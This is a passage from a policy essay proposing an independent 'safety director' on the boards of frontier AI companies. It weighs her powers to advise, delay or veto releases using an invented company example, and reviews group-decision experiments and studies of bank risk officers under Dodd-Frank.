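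The fee should reflect how much time the work takes. In the median country, only 46% of the officers in the EDPB's survey worked full time on data protection. A safety director with three other board seats could not keep up with a company that releases a new model every few months. A full-time director would depend on the fee for her living and spend her days among the people she had to judge. A reasonable compromise would be two or three days a week, with a limit on other posts and a fee that the board could not change during her term.

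### Staff, budget and information

A safety director without her own staff can read only what managers have prepared. Two or three analysts could rerun a calculation, or notice that the company had tested an earlier version of the model than the one it planned to release. But they would be expensive and hard to recruit, and the company's safety team might lose some of its best people to her office. A budget for outside experts would be cheaper, but the experts would need time to learn how the company worked, and there is little time just before a release.

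Control of the budget matters as well as its size. In the median country, 47% of the data protection officers who had a budget managed it independently. One regulator warned in the EDPB survey that an officer without that control may hesitate to criticise the organisation for fear that it will cut her funds. In the surveys that covered only private organisations, an average of 91% of respondents considered the officer's resources sufficient, against 66% in the surveys of public bodies. Frontier AI developers are private and rich, so they could pay for a similar office. The law would mainly have to stop them from cutting its budget after an unwelcome report.

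According to the law firm De Brauw (2022), European banking guidelines require a bank's anti-money-laundering compliance officer to report at least once a year on, among other things, whether the staff and technical resources for the work are sufficient. A safety director could report the same thing to the board and the regulator. If she reported that she could not check the company's cyber tests, the other directors could not later claim that they had relied on her to do so.

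The GDPR requires organisations to involve the data protection officer "properly and in a timely manner" in every issue concerning personal data, but only 23% of respondents in the median country said that their organisation consulted the officer every time such an issue came up. Officers most commonly reported to top management once or twice a year. In four countries, at least 30% of respondents said their organisation did not expect the officer to report to top management at all. Some organisations had placed the officer under a lower-level manager, with only a dotted line to top management on the organisation chart.

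An AI law would have to be much more specific. It could require the company to send the safety director the full results of its safety tests at the same time as the chief executive gets them, together with any written objections from staff. It could also give her the right to speak to any employee without a manager present. This matters because, as Campos and colleagues observe, staff at AI companies may discover new dangers by chance, and a fixed list of reports would not include a danger nobody had thought of. She would also need to hear about serious incidents in training and testing within a day or so, rather than at the next quarterly meeting.

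Such wide access has disadvantages. Test results can reveal how to misuse a model, and every additional recipient makes a leak more likely. Engineers may also write less frankly if they know that a director will read their first impressions. The GDPR addresses part of the problem by binding data protection officers to confidentiality, and an AI developer could let the director read the most dangerous material only on its own premises. The volume of material is harder to deal with, because a company could comply with the law and still keep the director uninformed by sending 4,000 pages on the evening before a vote. The rule should therefore also require a short summary signed by whoever ran the tests.

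### The power to delay or stop a release

The value of these rights depends on what the safety director can do with the information. She could be limited to giving advice, or she could have the power to delay a release for a limited time or to veto it.

Northmere, an invented AI company, plans to release a model on 15 June. On 1 June its safety team reports that expert testers got past the filters meant to stop the model from helping with biological weapons in 12% of their attempts, above the company's limit of 2%. The team needs until 22 June to repair the filters and repeat the test. The safety director wants to wait, but the chief executive wants to release on time and improve the filters afterwards, because the testers were unusually skilled and a rival is about to launch a similar model.

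Suppose also that a week's delay would cost Northmere $30 million in lost sales, and that releasing with weak filters would add a 0.5% chance of an attack causing $10 billion of damage. The expected harm is then $50 million, so society would be better off if the company waited. But if Northmere would pay for only a tenth of the damage, its own expected loss from an attack is $5 million, and the release looks profitable. A real board wouldn't have such precise figures, but even a well-informed one could make a decision that was bad for the public for this reason.

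**If the director can only advise**, she writes to the board on 2 June and explains her objection at a meeting a week later. She may persuade the other directors, since some may not have known about the 12% or may have assumed that the filters were easy to repair. But if they understand the problem and consider only the costs to the company, they will probably outvote her, and Northmere will release the model on 15 June. The law could make the board record why it rejected her advice, which might embarrass directors who had no good reason. The experience of data protection officers suggests that such a rule would need enforcing. In the median country, only 35% of respondents said that their organisation always documented its reasons for not following the officer's advice.

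**If the director can delay a release by ten days**, she files written reasons and the earliest release date becomes 25 June. The safety team finishes on 22 June, so the board can look at the new results before it decides. Her reasons would have to state which test the model failed and what result would satisfy her. This gives the company some protection, because a vague or mistaken objection would be easy to recognise. If the testers turned out to have set up the experiment wrongly, Northmere would have lost ten days.

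Ten days would be far too short for a more difficult repair. If the filters needed two months of work, the delay would end more than five weeks before they were ready, and the board could then release the model over her objection. She would still have had time to persuade the other directors or alert a regulator. Managers could also plan around the power by adding ten days to every schedule, or by holding back a bad test result until she had used her delay on something else. The law could counter the second tactic by allowing another delay whenever new evidence appeared.

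**If she has a veto**, Northmere cannot release the model until she agrees, whether the repair takes three weeks or two months. The veto also gives managers a strong reason to test early, to avoid discovering a problem two weeks before the launch. But the company would bear the full loss if she were wrong. She might also become too cautious, because she would be blamed for approving a model that caused a disaster but very little for holding back a harmless one. If the rival launched its similar model during the delay, Northmere could lose customers and the public would be hardly any safer.

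A veto could also affect who gets the job. A chief executive who would tolerate a difficult adviser has good reason to keep a difficult person out of a post with a veto. The other directors might also pay less attention, since the safety director's decision would settle the matter regardless of their views. Delaware law already lets a company create such a veto, but few companies are likely to do so voluntarily.

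The power to impose a short delay therefore seems the best general power, and OpenAI's safety committee can already delay that company's releases. A stronger rule could apply when a company misses a limit that it set in advance. Campos and colleagues recommend deciding before training which safeguards a model will need at each level of capability, and pausing development if the safeguards fall short. Under such a rule, Northmere's 12% result would stop the release automatically. The director would only have to confirm that the company had missed its limit, rather than defend a personal judgment against six colleagues. But managers would have a reason to set looser limits, so the director or a regulator would also need a say in setting them.

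The power should also cover a company's internal use of a model. If Northmere's engineers had been using the model to write code since May, delaying the launch would not stop it from behaving dangerously in that work. Stopping internal use is more disruptive than delaying a launch, however, because other projects may depend on the model. A director might reasonably have the power to restrict internal use for two or three days while the full board arranged to meet.

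### Reporting to a regulator

A data protection officer must cooperate with the privacy regulator and act as its contact point. Anti-money-laundering law goes further. A covered firm has a compliance officer as well as a compliance manager on its management body, and the officer must report suspicious transactions to the national financial intelligence unit, according to Springlex's online copy of the regulation (2024). A safety director could have no duty to report, a duty to answer the regulator's questions, or a duty to contact the regulator herself when she saw a serious danger.

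A duty to report would make it much harder for the company to ignore her. In the Northmere example, the other directors might reconsider if they knew that a regulator would read about the 12% the next morning. The reporting duty would also let her speak openly where her duty of confidentiality to the company might otherwise make that risky. But managers and engineers may stop confiding in someone who has to pass on what she hears. If the law threatened to punish her for missing a danger, she might report everything to be safe and bury the important warnings among trivial ones.

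Limiting the director's reporting duty to a few clear events would reduce both problems. The law could require her to notify the regulator when the board overrode her written objection to a release, when managers withheld test results from her, or when the company removed her early. Engineers could still bring her half-formed worries without setting off a government inquiry. The law would have to protect her from company lawsuits over these reports, and there would have to be a regulator with enough technical staff to read them within days.

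### Personal liability

The GDPR places legal responsibility on the organisation. A company that fails to appoint a data protection officer, or does not support her properly, risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. Poland's regulator has imposed a fine partly because an organisation did not involve its officer in its data processing. For an AI company with revenues of €20 billion, 2% would be €400 million, much more than the penalties in New York's AI law.

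Fining the company gives the safety director herself little reason to be careful. If she faces no penalty for leaving reports unread, the company may find somebody happy to take the fee and ask no questions. If the law instead made her pay whenever one of the company's models caused a catastrophe, hardly any competent person would accept the job, and whoever did would object to almost every release. It would also be unfair to punish her for a decision the other directors made against her advice.

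A narrower rule would penalise the director for failing to do her own job. She could face a fine or a ban from serving on boards if she ignored a serious warning, concealed one from the board or approved a release without looking at the evidence. The UK regime for senior bankers similarly holds named managers to account if they fail to take reasonable steps. A director who had read the reports, asked sensible questions and reached a judgment that turned out to be wrong would not be penalised. Companies usually insure their directors and cover their legal costs, so the rule would have to bar the company from paying the fine for her.

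The director's liability should also grow with her power. If she only advises, she could be held liable for dishonest or careless advice. If she can delay a release, she could reasonably be required to explain why she did not do so after a clear test failure. If she has a veto, she is close to making the release decision herself, and investigators would be right to ask why she allowed a dangerous model through.

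### Running the safety programme and judging it

Giving the safety director more power makes it harder for her to remain independent. The more decisions she makes about training and testing, the more of her own work she has to oversee, as a chief scientist would if she held the office. But if the director stays out of those decisions, she may not know enough to judge them.

The CJEU considered a version of this problem in the X-FAB case, which concerned a data protection officer who also chaired his company's works council, the body that represents employees. The court held that the officer may have other duties, but not ones that lead him to determine "the objectives and methods of processing personal data", because he has to review those independently. It left the German courts to decide whether chairing the works council had that effect. If the same test applied to AI, a safety director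 could not choose the goals or methods of a training run. She probably could not design the company's safety tests either, since she would have to judge whether they were good enough.

Many organisations have not kept the two roles apart. Under the GDPR, an organisation should assess the risks of its more dangerous data processing and ask its data protection officer for advice on it. In the median country, 33% of respondents told the EDPB that the officer drafted and carried out these assessments herself. In seven countries, more than a fifth said that the officer belonged to the highest level of management. The regulators did not establish how often this led to bad decisions. The responses do show that companies tend to give all the work on a subject to the one person who understands it.

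A board seat involves any safety director in the company's main decisions, which can make it harder for her to judge them independently. If she votes in January for a plan to release three models by the end of the year, she may find it harder in June to admit that one of them is not ready. She could abstain from votes on product strategy, but she would then lose the chance to object to a reckless plan when it was easiest to change, so abstaining would probably do more harm than good. It would be better to keep her out of management, let her vote on strategy and accept that she will not be fully independent.

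Two people can then divide the work. A named safety officer, employed full time, would run the tests, supervise the safety team and write the case for or against each release. The independent safety director would question that case, make sure the board heard the objections and decide whether to use her power to delay the release. Neither would need both complete knowledge and complete independence. European rules on money laundering already split the work between a compliance manager on the management body and a compliance officer, and De Brauw notes that the officer may not also carry out the independent audit. The separation of roles that Campos and colleagues recommend follows the same principle.

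The division works only if the officer tells the director the truth. If the chief executive can fire the safety officer at will, the officer may withhold bad news, leaving the director uninformed despite being independent. The law could therefore require the board to approve the officer's appointment and removal, much as Matheson describes for compliance officers at investment firms. The officer and the director should meet regularly without other managers present. Once or twice a year, the director could also have outsiders repeat an important test, because even an honest officer may be too proud of her methods to see their flaws.

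Having two responsible people also lets each blame the other. After an accident, the officer could claim that the director had approved the release, and the director could reply that the officer's report had reassured her. A written division of their duties would limit this. The officer would answer for whether the evidence was accurate and complete, and the director for whether the board had considered it and whether she had used her powers sensibly. At Northmere, the officer would be at fault if she left the 12% out of her report, and the director would be at fault if the officer reported it but the director did not raise it with the board.

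## Whether one director can change a board's deliberation: theory and group experiments

An independent safety director would usually have only one vote and know less about the company's models than the chief executive does. Her vote would probably rarely decide anything, so her main influence would have to come from what she tells the other directors. Psychologists have run many experiments on how groups treat a fact that only one member knows, and most of the groups handled such facts badly.

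### The information problem

A board is legally responsible for overseeing risk, but it learns about risk mostly from the executives it oversees. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes this as a principal-agent problem, in which one party relies on another who knows more and may want something different. Independent directors work part-time, while full-time executives write the board papers and may tell directors what they think the directors want to hear.

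The problem is probably worse at a frontier developer than in most other businesses. A director can't judge a model's dangers by chatting with it for an hour, the way a supermarket director can learn about a shop by walking around it. Schuett points out that the people who test a model during training are often the people who built it. They have strong reasons to want it released quickly, and may play down a worrying result without realising it. Laboratory tests may also reveal little about how the model will behave once millions of people use it. A director could therefore read an honest summary of the tests and still misjudge the risk.

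### The three lines model

Many companies, especially banks, try to address this problem with the three lines model, which divides risk management among three groups. Operational managers, the first line, take the risks and have to control them. Specialists in risk and compliance, the second line, help those managers and challenge their decisions. Internal audit, the third line, is independent of management. It checks the work of the first two and reports to the board.

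Schuett (2022) applied the model to AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, separating roles much as Campos and colleagues recommend. Research leads and product managers would control the risks of their own projects, and the risk management and legal teams would monitor them. The chief risk officer would tell the board how serious the risks were, and the head of internal audit would tell it how far to trust that assessment. For example, if the chief risk officer reported that an AI model had refused 98% of dangerous requests, the head of internal audit might add that the testers had written all the requests in English.

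A safety director would sit on the board that receives the three lines' reports, and would not belong to any of the lines herself. Her job would be to read those reports closely, notice what was missing and explain the important parts to the other directors. Schuett argues that part-time directors need an "independent ally" inside the company to oversee executives effectively, and sees internal audit as that ally. Internal audit could also take confidential complaints from engineers who feared retaliation. Without an internal audit team, a safety director would have to check the company's claims with her own small staff. In 2022 Schuett found that the big technology companies had internal auditors, who often neglected AI's risks to society, while specialised AI developers did not appear to have any. The internal team promised in the White House accord could fill this gap if it were independent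 of the managers whose work it checked.

There is very little evidence that the three lines model reduces risk. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it works. He cites one survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinationals in Germany, in which managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones. Managers' perceptions are weak evidence, however, since an audit could reassure them without making anything safer. Critics also complain that putting several people in charge leaves nobody really in charge. Making one director responsible for ensuring that all three lines did their work would partly answer that complaint. Critics have also noticed that risk teams may not realise they see only what operational managers choose to show them,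 and the director would face the same problem.

### What one vote is worth

Suppose that a board of nine decides by majority whether to release a model. The safety director's vote changes the result only when the other eight split four to four. If each of them votes independently and favours release with probability p, the chance of an even split is

70 × p⁴ × (1 − p)⁴

where 70 is the number of ways to pick which four of the eight vote for release. When p is 0.5, the director decides the outcome in 27% of votes. When p is 0.8, she decides it in 4.6%, and when p is 0.9, in only 0.5%. The lower figures are probably closer to real life, because by the time a release reaches the board, managers have usually spent months preparing it and most directors expect to approve it.

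Directors do not vote independently either. They read the same papers and listen to the same chief executive, and most of them would rather not be the only one to object. Imagine that management's presentation is convincing half the time, so that each of the eight then favours release with probability 0.9, and unconvincing the other half, when the probability is 0.1. Each director still favours release half the time overall, but the chance of an even split falls from 27% to 0.5%. (A board divided into two fixed camps of four would be the opposite case, since the safety director would then decide every vote.)

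The safety director can influence the outcome much more by changing her colleagues' minds than by voting. If the other eight directors each favour release with probability 0.8, her voting against it lowers the chance of board approval from 99% to 94%. If she also shows them test results that lower each one's probability to 0.6, the chance of approval falls to 59%.

The safety director could also influence what the board votes on. If she can put items on the agenda, directors can discuss a safety problem months before a launch, when it is easier to fix, rather than a week before. She could also propose releasing the model to a few hundred trusted users first, which some directors might support even if they would never vote to block a release.

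The safety director's written dissent would matter mostly because a court might read it later, which gives the other directors a reason to answer her at the time. She should write it herself, because ordinary minutes might leave out what she contributed. *Information Sharing and Cognitive Centrality* cites a 1995 study by Stewart and Stasser, who found that groups' written summaries were more likely to include facts that everybody had known beforehand than facts that only one member had known.

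### How groups treat what only one member knows

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked US students in groups of four to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student body president. Candidate A was the best, with eight good points to each rival's four and the same number of bad points. In some groups, every student read everything about all three candidates. In the others, each student read all of A's bad points but only two of his good ones, so A looked mediocre to each student even though the group together had read all eight. Psychologists now call this a hidden profile, because nobody can see the best option until the members combine what they know.

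Of the 18 groups whose members had all read everything, 83% chose A. Of the 38 groups whose information was scattered among their members, only 18% did, although the researchers had told the students that others in their group might know things they didn't. Students in these groups mostly reminded one another of what they already liked, and after the discussions they remembered more good points about the winner than before but no more of its bad points.

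Stasser and Titus offer two explanations. People tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer. A fact that many people know also has more chances to come up. If each of nine directors has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact she knows, a fact that all nine know will come up 96% of the time, but a fact that only one knows will come up 30% of the time. A safety director could solve this part of the problem by always raising what she had learned. This should help, since Winquist and Larson's *Information pooling* (1998) found that the quality of groups' decisions depended only on how much unshared information they discussed. The tendency to favour facts that support an existing preference is harder to overcome, because her colleagues may hear her and carry on as before.

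Later researchers have replicated the basic result many times, mostly with students. Coffeng, Van Steenbergen and colleagues (2021), in *Quality of group decisions by board members*, tested 141 paid professional board members of Dutch non-profit organisations. In groups of three, they picked the best of three candidates for a management job. Eight other board members had read the complete profiles in advance, and all eight had chosen the same candidate. Only 8 of the 42 groups that reached a decision (19%) chose that candidate, almost the same share as the student groups in 1985, yet the groups were fairly confident that they had chosen correctly. When at least two members of a group had preferred the same candidate before the discussion, the group picked that candidate 83% of the time.

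If the law gives the test results only to the safety director, it deliberately creates a hidden profile. Groups in the experiments did far better when every member had the evidence from the start, so the director should usually send the main results to the whole board, in a form non-specialists can follow, before anyone has settled on an opinion. Full access would still be useful to the director, because someone has to find the few important pages among thousands. She could keep the most dangerous technical details to herself, as long as the other directors learned what they implied.

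### A lone dissenter

In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) examined whether disagreement helps groups make decisions. They had 135 groups of three students choose an airline pilot from four candidates. Each student first read a description of the candidates and privately named a favourite, and the researchers used these preferences to form the groups.

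| What members thought before the discussion | Groups | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone had read all the information | 19 | 100% |
| Information scattered; all three preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Information scattered; members disagreed, but nobody preferred the best candidate | 46 | 26% |
| Information scattered; members disagreed, and one preferred the best candidate | 42 | 62% |

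Groups were more likely to choose the best candidate when their members disagreed at the start, even if none of them favored that candidate, because disagreement led to a longer and fuller discussion. Groups that began in disagreement talked for about 26 minutes and mentioned 71% of the information they had, compared with about 15 minutes and 54% for groups that began in agreement. Having one member who favored the best candidate helped considerably more, mainly because the group then spent more time discussing that candidate.

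This is the most encouraging experiment for supporters of a safety director, but two features of it make her chances look better than they are. The researchers required a unanimous decision, so a student who disagreed could hold out until the others had dealt with her arguments, whereas a board can outvote a safety director. The power to delay a release for ten days would give her some of that student's bargaining power, which is a reason to grant it regardless of how long repairs take. The dissenter was also one of three people, while a safety director might be one of nine. In the 1985 experiment with groups of four, all seven groups that chose the best candidate despite scattered information had happened to start with at least two supporters of that candidate. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which groups with a single dissenter found the right answer only 5%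 of the time. A safety director would therefore be much better off with one ally on the board, and might do well to look for one in the week before a meeting.

The students in these groups disagreed because they actually preferred different candidates. A safety director would have been appointed to raise objections, which makes her a little like a devil's advocate, who argues against a proposal at the group's request. The evidence on such assigned roles is mixed. Coffeng and colleagues had each member of some groups of board members draw a card and speak for the candidate on it. Other groups filled in a table of advantages and disadvantages. Of the 21 groups that used either procedure, 3 chose the best candidate, compared with 5 of the 21 that used neither, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But *Uncovering hidden profiles* reports that groups with a devil's advocate made better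 decisions than groups that discussed freely, though they also had more personal conflict. The benefit may shrink when the best option is harder to find.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compares devil's advocates with people who sincerely disagree. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues list the study among experiments in which exposure to a dissenting opinion improved people's individual solutions to problems, but they warn that the results might not apply to group discussion, because reading an opposing view is very different from arguing in person with someone who holds it.

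A safety director's role is assigned, but she can still avoid objecting out of habit. Suppose that 5% of planned releases are seriously dangerous. If she objects to all of those and to 90% of the safe ones, her objection raises the probability of danger from 5% to only 5.5%, and her colleagues would be right to take little notice. If she instead objects to 80% of the dangerous releases and 10% of the safe ones, her objection raises it to about 30%. She would miss some dangerous releases, but her colleagues would learn far more from her objections. They could recognize that her objections were informative only if she had approved most releases and explained why.

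### Knowing that she will have to answer for it

Supporters also hope a director who knows she will have to explain her decisions will make them more carefully. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed research on how people make judgments and choices when they expect to justify them to others. Accountability can reduce biases, leave them unchanged or make them worse, depending on the circumstances.

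One of those circumstances is who the person is accountable to. *Do the Right Thing* describes an experiment in which staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they felt accountable to, rather than the most accurate information. A safety director who needs the chief executive's support to keep her seat might do the same, and describe a test failure as "an area for further work". If she also reports to a regulator, she has an audience that wants to hear about the failure, though she may then be tempted to exaggerate it.

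It also matters whether others judge her by what she did or by what happened afterwards. Catastrophes should be rare even among reckless releases, so outcomes are weak evidence of how well she is doing. In the Northmere example, releasing the model with weak filters added a 0.5% chance of a serious attack, so a director who approved it without scrutiny would look sensible 199 times out of 200. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* reviews experimental research that emphasises the benefits of holding people to account for how they reach decisions, and notes blind spots in that research. For a safety director, judging the process would mean asking whether she read the evidence, sought out people who disagreed and gave reasons. The danger is that she learns to produce impressive paperwork while approving everything.

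### The laboratory and the boardroom

Coffeng and colleagues tested board members, so it is hard to dismiss all these findings as applying only to undergraduates. But the task was artificial and took 30 minutes in all, and participants had to hand back their information sheets before the discussion. A real director can keep the papers in front of her, phone an engineer and ask to postpone the decision. Coffeng and colleagues note that letting groups consult the information during discussion has led them to share more of it. The researchers also did not tell the board members that each of them had received different information, which real directors would normally know.

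Directors also know one another. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave groups of three a crime to solve. When each member had clues that the others lacked, groups of strangers were less likely to identify the culprit than groups of three acquaintances or groups of two acquaintances and a stranger. An established board may therefore share information better than most laboratory groups, and adding one outsider would not necessarily remove this advantage.

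In other ways it is harder to speak up in a boardroom. The students had no chief executive at the table, no shares that would gain from a particular answer and no reason to hide what they knew. They failed to mention facts because they forgot them or didn't see their importance. An executive who leaves a bad test result out of the board papers may be doing so deliberately, and better discussion will not bring it out unless somebody else has seen the result. The experiments therefore test how a board uses information its members already have, not whether a safety director could obtain information that executives withhold.

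The tasks also had correct answers, which the researchers set by counting good and bad points. But whether to release a model depends partly on how much risk to strangers a company should accept in return for profits and useful products. Nine directors could share every fact and still disagree about that, so a safety director who lost the argument would not necessarily have failed to communicate.

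Differences in power may also cause problems. *When Power and Expertise Collide, How Do Groups Decide?* (2024) reports that people considered a process less fair and expected it to be less successful when they knew that the best performers did not have the power to decide. This suggests that a board's morale would suffer if all its members recognised the safety director's expertise but ignored her advice. However, the finding concerns perceptions and expectations, and a board uncomfortable with this situation might be more likely to give her the power she lacked.

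### Whether the other directors would stop paying attention

The main theoretical argument against naming a safety director is that the other directors would leave the subject to her. Gesser, Juergens and Regner make this argument about AI experts on boards in general. Once reading the test results is her job, the other directors can feel justified in skipping them, and then nobody else is looking for problems she misses.

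Appointing a safety director could make a board less likely to notice a danger if the other directors then read their papers less carefully. Suppose the board papers contain a sign of danger that each of nine ordinary directors has a 20% chance of noticing, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them notices it is 87%. If a safety director with a 70% chance of noticing it replaces one of the nine, the board's chance rises to 95% as long as the others read as carefully as before. If the others stop reading altogether, it falls to 70%. The board's chance stays at 87% if each of the others becomes about half as likely to notice the sign as before.

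The result is very different for a danger that only an expert would recognise. If each ordinary director has a 2% chance of noticing it, the chance that at least one of nine will notice it is only 17%. Appointing the safety director raises this to at least 70%, even if the other directors stop reading the board papers. The objection is therefore strong for problems that any sensible person could spot, such as an implausible schedule or a chief executive who dodges questions, but weak for problems such as a flaw in the design of a test, and frontier developers face both kinds.

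Baumann and Bonner (2013), in *Is Your Team Using Its Biggest Resource?*, report that groups whose members know each other's expertise discuss information more thoroughly, weigh it more appropriately and generally perform better. This counts against the objection, since a title is one way to tell a group who the expert is. In another experiment, experts shared more information when the group knew that they were experts, but the researchers did not find that they drew more out of the other members. In Schulz-Hardt and colleagues' experiment, the majorities contributed about as much information as the lone dissenter, but nobody had told them that a particular subject was her responsibility.

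Coffeng and colleagues provide some support for the objection. Their board members felt they had weighed the advantages and disadvantages better when they used one of the two discussion procedures, but their choices were no better. A safety director might reassure a board in the same way. The directors would remember that she had spoken for 20 minutes and that they had asked questions, and conclude that they had dealt with safety.

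None of these experiments tested whether members lose interest in a subject when a colleague is in charge of it for a year. A group that meets once for half an hour has no time to develop the habit of leaving a subject to one person. Evidence about this has to come from real organisations, such as banks with chief risk officers and the South Korean companies that shifted responsibility onto their safety officers.

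The law could make it harder for the other directors to leave safety to the safety director. It could state that the whole board remains responsible for safety, and require each director who votes for a major release to record, in a sentence or two, her answer to the safety director's main concern. Some would copy the answer from the company's lawyers, but a director who had not read the summary would at least have to find out what the concern was.

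## Studies of firms required to appoint risk and safety officers

American banks probably offer the most useful statistical evidence on the effects of legally requiring companies to put someone in charge of risk. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, required large banks to set up a board risk committee, and regulators later required the very largest to appoint a chief risk officer too. Some banks already had these arrangements, so researchers could compare them with banks that had to create them. Banks that had chosen to give their risk officers real standing fared better in the crisis than others. But creating a committee because the law required it did not make banks noticeably safer.

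It is hard to tell from voluntary appointments whether risk officers make banks safer. A cautious bank is likely to hire a strong risk officer and also to avoid reckless loans, and it might have avoided them without the officer. A reckless bank that hires one because the law requires it may not become more cautious. A law requiring safety directors would mainly change companies that would not otherwise have appointed one, so studies of required appointments are the better guide to its effects.

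### Banks that chose strong risk officers

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed US banking groups, which held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They scored each group on six measures for every year from 1994 to 2009 and combined the scores into a single index. Four measures concerned the chief risk officer: whether the group had one, whether she was an executive officer, whether she was among the five best-paid executives, and how her pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two concerned the board committee that oversaw risk: whether at least one of its independent directors had worked in finance, and whether it met more often than the average committee.

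Their main measure of danger was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. For the average bank this was 4.7%. Banks whose index was one standard deviation higher (roughly the gap between a typical bank and one stronger than five-sixths of the others) had 5.4% lower tail risk the following year, a fall of about 4.4% instead of 4.7%. When Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself in different years, the reduction was 13.2%, which would make the fall about 4.1%.

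Banks with a higher index in 2005 and 2006 also had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns during the crisis years of 2007 and 2008. Each standard deviation increase in the index was associated with 10.6% lower tail risk. Ellul and Yerramilli urge caution about the size of these crisis effects, because the comparison could not account for unobserved differences between the banks. They found no statistically significant difference in holdings of the risky mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis once they allowed for the disproportionately large holdings of the biggest banks, although banks with a higher index seemed to hold fewer before that adjustment.

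Only 40% of the banks had a chief risk officer or equivalent in 1994, but all of them did by 2008. Even in 2009, the officer was among the five best-paid executives at only 43.5% of the banks. By the time of the crisis, the banks therefore differed mostly in the officer's standing and in how active and experienced the committee was. If the same holds for AI companies, a safety director's access, staff and powers would matter more than the title.

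A bank's culture could still explain both its careful lending and its respect for its risk officer. Ellul and Yerramilli looked for signs of this in how banks responded to the Russian financial crisis of 1998. The banks that suffered most in the crisis had weaker risk management than other banks over the next decade and improved it no faster. If banks adjusted their controls to suit the risks they faced, these banks should have strengthened theirs the most. The finding suggests that some banks had an aggressive culture that bad experiences did little to change.

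Comparing each bank with itself over time removes the effect of any culture that stayed the same, and the link between strong risk management and low tail risk remained. But a board might respond to a bad year by cutting risky lending and promoting the risk officer at the same time, which would make the promotion look more effective than it was. Ellul and Yerramilli ran two further statistical tests and concluded that such changes could not explain the whole result, although they accept that the two explanations are very difficult to separate.

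*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) used 2006 data on 372 US banks to examine whether the risk officer's reporting line was related to share returns and return on equity between July 2007 and December 2008. Banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board did significantly better than the rest, while those whose risk officer reported to the chief executive did significantly worse. A separate risk committee made no detectable difference.

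This is some evidence for having a named safety officer report directly to the board, but it is not strong. Only 49 of the 372 banks had a risk officer among their top executives, so the comparison of reporting lines probably rests on few banks. A chief executive who lets the risk officer report directly to the board may also be unusually careful in other ways.

Aebi and colleagues found no sign that having a more independent board protected banks in the financial crisis, and in some of their comparisons banks with more independent boards did worse. They suggest that boards had pushed banks to maximise shareholders' wealth, which before 2007 meant taking risks that looked profitable. Shareholders would normally elect an independent safety director too. Having no career at the company to protect would not by itself make her more cautious than the shareholders.

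### The Dodd-Frank natural experiment

The Dodd-Frank requirement let researchers study banks that had not chosen to create a risk committee. Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, treated the requirement as a natural experiment, since the law rather than a researcher decided which banks had to comply.

Every listed bank with at least $10 billion of assets needed a risk committee by July 2015. The committee had to be separate from the board's other committees, have an independent chair and meet at least once a quarter. All its members had to understand risk management, and at least one had to be an expert in it. By January 2015, banks with at least $50 billion also needed a chief risk officer who reported to both the chief executive and the risk committee. These rules are more detailed than the board clause in the White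 House accord.

Balasubramanyan and colleagues began with 52 banks that were above the $10 billion threshold both when the law passed and in 2014. In 2010, 14 of them lacked the required committee and would have to create one. The other 38 already had one, so they served as the comparison group.

The researchers measured how much risk fell at the 14 banks after 2010 and subtracted how much it fell at the other 38. They needed this comparison because the end of the crisis was making almost every bank's shares steadier, and the Dodd-Frank Act contained many other rules, including regular tests of whether banks could survive a severe recession. Both groups went through the same recovery, so if the other new rules affected them equally, the remaining difference should be the effect of having to create a committee. For each of the 14 banks, the researchers also left out the years between the law's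 passage and the bank's compliance. If a bank set up its committee in 2012, they compared the years up to 2010 with the years from 2013.

As an invented example, suppose that the typical daily swing in share price fell from 3.0% to 2.0% at the banks that had to create a committee, and from 3.0% to 2.2% at the banks that already had one. Risk would have fallen by 1.0 percentage point in the first group and 0.8 in the second, and the difference of 0.2 points would be the estimated effect of the new committees. In the real data, risk fell sharply in both groups and slightly more at the banks that already had committees, but the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

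Balasubramanyan and colleagues also compared banks on either side of the $10 billion size threshold. A bank with $11 billion of assets is much like one with $9 billion, except that the law requires only the larger one to have a risk committee. If committees reduced risk, risk should drop sharply at the threshold. The researchers found no significant drop among banks with $3 billion to $17 billion of assets.

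There was much less evidence on chief risk officers, because only 4 banks had to appoint one and 19 already had one. Risk fell less at the four banks, and the difference was equal to 23% of the median bank's daily share-price swings. The difference was statistically significant, but trouble at one or two of the four banks could have produced it, so it is weak evidence that risk officers make banks riskier.

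The researchers later extended the data to 2018 and tried 120 combinations of methods and risk measures (*What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023). The required committees and officers were associated with significantly lower risk in 3% of the results, significantly higher risk in 14%, and no significant difference in the other 83%. Even if the requirement had no effect, a few percent of the results would show a reduction by chance, so the 3% is not evidence that it worked.

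### What the experiment could have missed

A study with only 14 banks in the group that matters could easily miss a modest benefit. Share prices move for many reasons, and a fall in risk of about 5%, the smaller effect that Ellul and Yerramilli found, would probably be indistinguishable from ordinary differences between banks. The results make it unlikely that the requirement greatly reduced risk at these banks, but they are weaker evidence against a small reduction.

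The crisis could also have hidden a benefit at the banks with new committees. The two groups had similar risk beforehand, but risk then rose more at the banks that already had committees, so it had further to fall afterwards. Balasubramanyan and colleagues still found no significant effect on share-price swings when they excluded 2008 and 2009, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

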